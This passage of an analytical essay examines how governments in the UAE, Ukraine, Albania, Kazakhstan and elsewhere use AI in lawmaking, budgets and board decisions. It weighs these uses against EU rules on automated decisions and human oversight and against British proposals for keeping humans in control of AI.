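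The act still needed parliament's approval, so the AI had no formal power over it. Members of parliament don't write most of the laws they vote on, but they can ask the government lawyer who drafted a clause why she used "may" instead of "must". If an official pasted in the clause from a chatbot without thinking about it, perhaps nobody had a reason for choosing that word.

The Emirates have a more ambitious plan. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the government approved an AI system for law-making in April 2025, with a target of speeding up the process by as much as 70%. Faster drafting could leave less time for objections. The public also has few ways to reject a law, because the partly elected Federal National Council only advises on legislation, so keeping the final say with people does not necessarily give it to the public.

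Using AI to check a draft law for mistakes seems safer than using it to write one, because people can verify any mistake the AI reports. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found a flaw in a gambling law. The flaw let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, has since encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI on the notes that explain each clause of a bill, but has warned against relying on it too much.

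The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to help write the supporting text for new regulations. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned in Stokel-Walker's article that a judge can strike down a rule if officials fail to follow the required procedure properly. American courts can therefore examine how an agency reached its decision as well as who signed it. British courts do not review Acts of Parliament in this way.

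### Forecasting who gains and who loses

Ukraine's government is testing an AI that reports who would benefit from government decisions, according to 24 Kanal's *Як штучний інтелект допомагає владі та які наслідки це матиме для держави?*. The AI produces a table showing whether the state, a financial or industrial group, or a particular business would benefit, and whether the effects on citizens and on entrepreneurs would be positive, neutral or negative. The ministry responsible hopes to expose hidden interests and corruption. Eventually, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament would receive such a table before every final decision.

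The ministry insists that a person will always make the final decision and acknowledges that the results are not yet fully reliable. But even an accurate table does not show who gains or loses, or how much. "Negative for citizens" could mean a small loss for everyone or the loss of a few people's homes. In the flood city, the harbour plan and its rival might both count as "positive for citizens", although they protect different people.

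The ministry also thinks AI could propose national budgets. Its example is a request for a budget that achieves 2% growth, maintains military spending and raises soldiers' pay. People would set these goals, but the goals don't determine whether to fund them by reducing pensions or closing rural schools.

Dunn reports that AI helped analyse British government departments' requests for money in the 2025 Spending Review, which set public spending for several years. Ministers fought over the money as usual, and it is unclear whether the analysis changed how much any department received. Dunn argues that foreign software now helps decide how much Britain spends on schools and hospitals, but his evidence shows only that AI was used in the analysis.

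### Advising ministers and presidents

In June 2025, the UAE's prime minister announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, a ministerial council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* gives the starting date as January 2026. The move followed trials with the cabinet, according to Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government*. By 2026, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* described the system as a current member of these boards.

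These statements establish that the system has the role, but not that its advice is good or that ministers follow it. To judge its influence, outsiders would need its recommendations, the cabinet's decisions and some record of what ministers thought beforehand. Cabinets usually keep these secret, and there are good reasons to let ministers argue in private, so a cabinet is one of the hardest places to measure reliance on AI.

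An AI can also influence politics without any official role. In 2026, critics said South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, could undermine the independence of two investigative bodies by inviting their officials to a cabinet meeting. Lee replied on social media that he had checked with Gemini. The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* describes the outcry that followed. Before taking office, Lee had said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis.

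Lee made the decision himself, and a president may consult whomever he likes. This case was different because he used the AI's answer to defend himself in public. His critics were judging independence, which has no agreed test, and a differently worded question may get a different answer. If he had published the question and the full reply, people could at least have judged the reasons. Gemini's agreement alone gave his critics no more reason to change their minds than an aide's agreement would have.

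### Albania's AI minister

Diella began as a virtual assistant on the website where Albanians apply for public services. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the state's information agency developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella would manage and award every public contract with private companies, according to The Express Tribune's *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), a Reuters report. Rama promised tenders that were "100% free of corruption".

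Albania's constitution was an obstacle to making the AI system Diella a minister, since it requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that observers regarded the appointment as symbolic. Diella's title and a speech are not evidence that it awards government contracts. Shehu, a reporter for the German broadcaster DW, wrote that Diella "could one day" make official decisions, which suggests that it was not yet making them.

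A year later, investigators were looking into an alleged scheme to rig tenders at the agency that built Diella, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation concerns the agency, not any choice the software made, but it still shows the weakness in Rama's argument that technology has no friends and doesn't accept a coffee. People who have friends and relatives to favour still choose the software's data and set its criteria.

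Rama's description has changed too. At the United Nations in September 2026, he said Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). This description is much closer to what Diella did before it became a minister.

The actress Anila Bisha is suing the government for €1 million because Diella, its AI minister, uses her face and voice. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that she had agreed to appear as a website assistant but not as a minister. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue. The lawsuit shows how an AI's role can grow beyond what people originally agreed to. Bisha's claim protects only her own image, however, so a citizen who objects to an AI minister would need a different legal argument.

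Albania's other uses of AI have attracted less attention but might matter more. The government uses AI to translate laws and align them with those of the European Union, which Albania wants to join (Brojka, 2026, *AI in public Procurement*). It also plans to give 83 members of parliament AI assistants that would summarise sessions they had missed and suggest responses during debates, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*. If many members took their arguments from the same system, debates could include far fewer independent opinions.

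### An AI with a vote in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI called SKAI a vote on its board and presented it as an independent member (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and can draw on the board's decisions since 2008. The government owns the fund and chooses its board, which the prime minister chairs.

At its first meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75%, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The same figures show that the number of producers fell from 516 to 497. A director who wanted to help small firms might have emphasised that fall instead.

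Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election in 2025. Attendance does not show how SKAI voted or whether it changed anyone's mind. On a board of eight, its vote can affect the result only if the seven people split four to three, assuming they all vote and a simple majority is enough. SKAI's analysis, which reaches all seven before they vote, probably gives it more influence than its vote does.

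Kazakh law may not allow the AI on Samruk-Kazyna's board to vote. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that under Kazakh company law only a natural person can be a director. The fund replied that a special law lets the government elect its board. Ospanov, a lawyer, answers that this law establishes who elects the directors but not who is eligible.

He also considers absentee ballots, which the board used at 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025. If a person signs SKAI's ballot, that could count as delegation, which the law forbids. If nobody signs it, the board might have to exclude SKAI from the quorum. He advises investors to get a written promise that they will be compensated if a court cancels a decision because SKAI took part.

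The fund has since described SKAI's position more modestly. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four people as independent directors and SKAI as a member. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft stock market document from the national railway company, calls it an additional member "on a pilot basis". SKAI does not seem independent in the usual sense, since it runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies.

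In *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, Samruk-Kazyna says it aims to make up to 70% of decisions with AI support within two years, as it extends its AI assistant to its companies. "AI support" could mean anything from finding the minutes of past meetings to recommending a major investment, so meeting the target would reveal little about who was making the decisions.

### When a score counts as a decision

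The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on which decisions people must make. None of the governments in the table belongs to the EU, but Albania would have to adopt these rules if it joined. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must have safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human intervene, to state their view and to contest the decision.

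The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidelines that require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's highest court considered a related loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only provided information and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

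Otherwise, the applicant would have had no effective protection. The bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency that could explain it would deny having made a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost all consumer loan applicants who had low scores. The judges left it to that court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

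Under this ruling, an adviser can effectively make a decision that someone else formally makes. But the ruling does not set a percentage at which advice becomes a decision. A bank that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 clearly relies on it heavily, but one that follows it in 70 would be harder to classify, particularly if it would have made most of the same decisions without the score.

Article 22 is still of little help to the flood city. The harbour plan may force a family to sell its house, which is a significant effect, but an AI that compares walls by water level, cost and total damage evaluates the plans rather than the family. The article would be more relevant if the AI used homeowners' ages and incomes to choose who had to sell first. And if the council seriously debated the plan, the decision would not be solely automated.

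Britain kept the article when it left the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions as long as people can challenge them. Like the EU article, the British law concerns decisions about individuals.

### What a human overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system or decide not to use it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

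These requirements are better than asking for a signature, but they don't require anyone to show that the overseer catches mistakes. In experiments, radiologists and caseworkers followed wrong suggestions, and there is little reason to expect a warning about automation bias would have stopped them. The article also doesn't require a person to approve each decision for most high-risk systems. An exception is identifying people by their faces or other physical features, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

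Whether the article applies depends mainly on a list of uses. The list includes hiring, school admissions, credit scores, public benefits, policing and border control, most of which involve decisions about individuals. It also includes the safety of water, gas and electricity supplies, and systems intended to influence how people vote. An AI that tries to persuade residents before a referendum on the sea wall could therefore be high-risk. An AI that ranks 400 flood plans for the council, drafts the flood levy or proposes the city's budget is not on the list.

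A system on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only performs a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. But preparing a shortlist can influence the decision, and the developer assesses the system before it goes on the market, when nobody relies on it yet.

Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed this until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. European governments can therefore keep using most of these systems for another year without meeting the requirement, though the GDPR still applies.

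### Evidence that oversight works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some insist that officials be free to reject an algorithm's advice, and some demand that human oversight be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green found that the evidence mostly contradicts this.

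He thinks such policies can make matters worse. A promise of human oversight reassures the public, so governments can introduce algorithms they might otherwise have had to abandon. When something goes wrong, the official who failed to notice takes the blame, while the managers who bought the algorithm and the company that sold it escape it. In the flood city, an engineer given a week to check 1,000 forecasts would take the blame for an error they missed.

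Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all and present evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved this justification. This would move the burden of proof from critics to the government and make the decision to rely on AI a political one.

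The flood city could meet this standard for its forecasts by publishing how many planted errors its engineers caught, first in a trial and then every year. Small towns might struggle to pay for this, but several could share one trial if they used the same system and gave their engineers about the same amount of time.

Green's test is harder to apply to choices about values. If a council changes the AI's weights to protect the poorer district first, there is no correct answer to check the change against, so the city can't tell whether it was a correction or a mistake. The city could still test whether councillors understand what the weights do, which they must in order to oversee that part of the AI's work. For instance, it could ask them which plan would rank first if a resident's safety counted twice as much.

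### The rules for laws and budgets

Most of the laws that cover collective decisions are older and don't mention AI. Parliaments have to vote on bills and budgets, Albania's constitution requires ministers to be people, and Kazakh company law requires the same of directors. These rules reserve the formal act for a person, but they don't require that person to have formed an opinion. An Albanian minister could sign every contract that Diella recommended, and a council can validly adopt a flood plan even if no councillor has read the report.

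The reason for this restraint is that courts would gain great power over elected politicians if they examined whether lawmakers had thought hard enough about a bill. Politicians have always relied on party leaders and civil servants to tell them how to vote. Judges can more safely check procedures. A law could require governments to disclose when AI prepared the options, publish the weights it used and let legislators see the plans it rejected, and judges could enforce it without assessing how lawmakers thought.

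Residents have some protection in the meantime. In many countries, a family that loses its home to a sea wall can demand compensation or ask a court to review whether the council followed the proper procedure. But this happens after the council has chosen the plan, and a family that wins compensation may still lose its home. Residents whom the plan leaves unprotected often have a weaker claim than those whose property it takes, although they may lose just as much in the next flood.

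### A call for humans to keep control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior members of parliament that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He was mainly worried about AI that could build better versions of itself without human direction. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

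The compact would have four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham did not define "control". It could mean being able to switch a system off, approving each of its decisions, or setting its goals. A flood council that has approved 95 of the AI's plans in a row without reading them still has control if that means being able to switch the AI off, but has lost it if control means understanding a plan well enough to reject it for a good reason. The first guardrail requires more than an off switch, because people must notice when something is going wrong, but Burnham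 did not explain how to test whether they can.

Burnham also left open which humans should have control. They could be a company's engineers, seven appointed experts or an unelected minister. He did say that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, which favours politicians over companies. But this does not settle whether those governments may delegate decisions to experts, or how much of their own work they may leave to AI.

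The government has promised that its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Those standards could supply the missing definition. For advisory AI, they could follow Green and require a government to show how many of the system's mistakes its officials catch, and whether those officials could still do the work without it.
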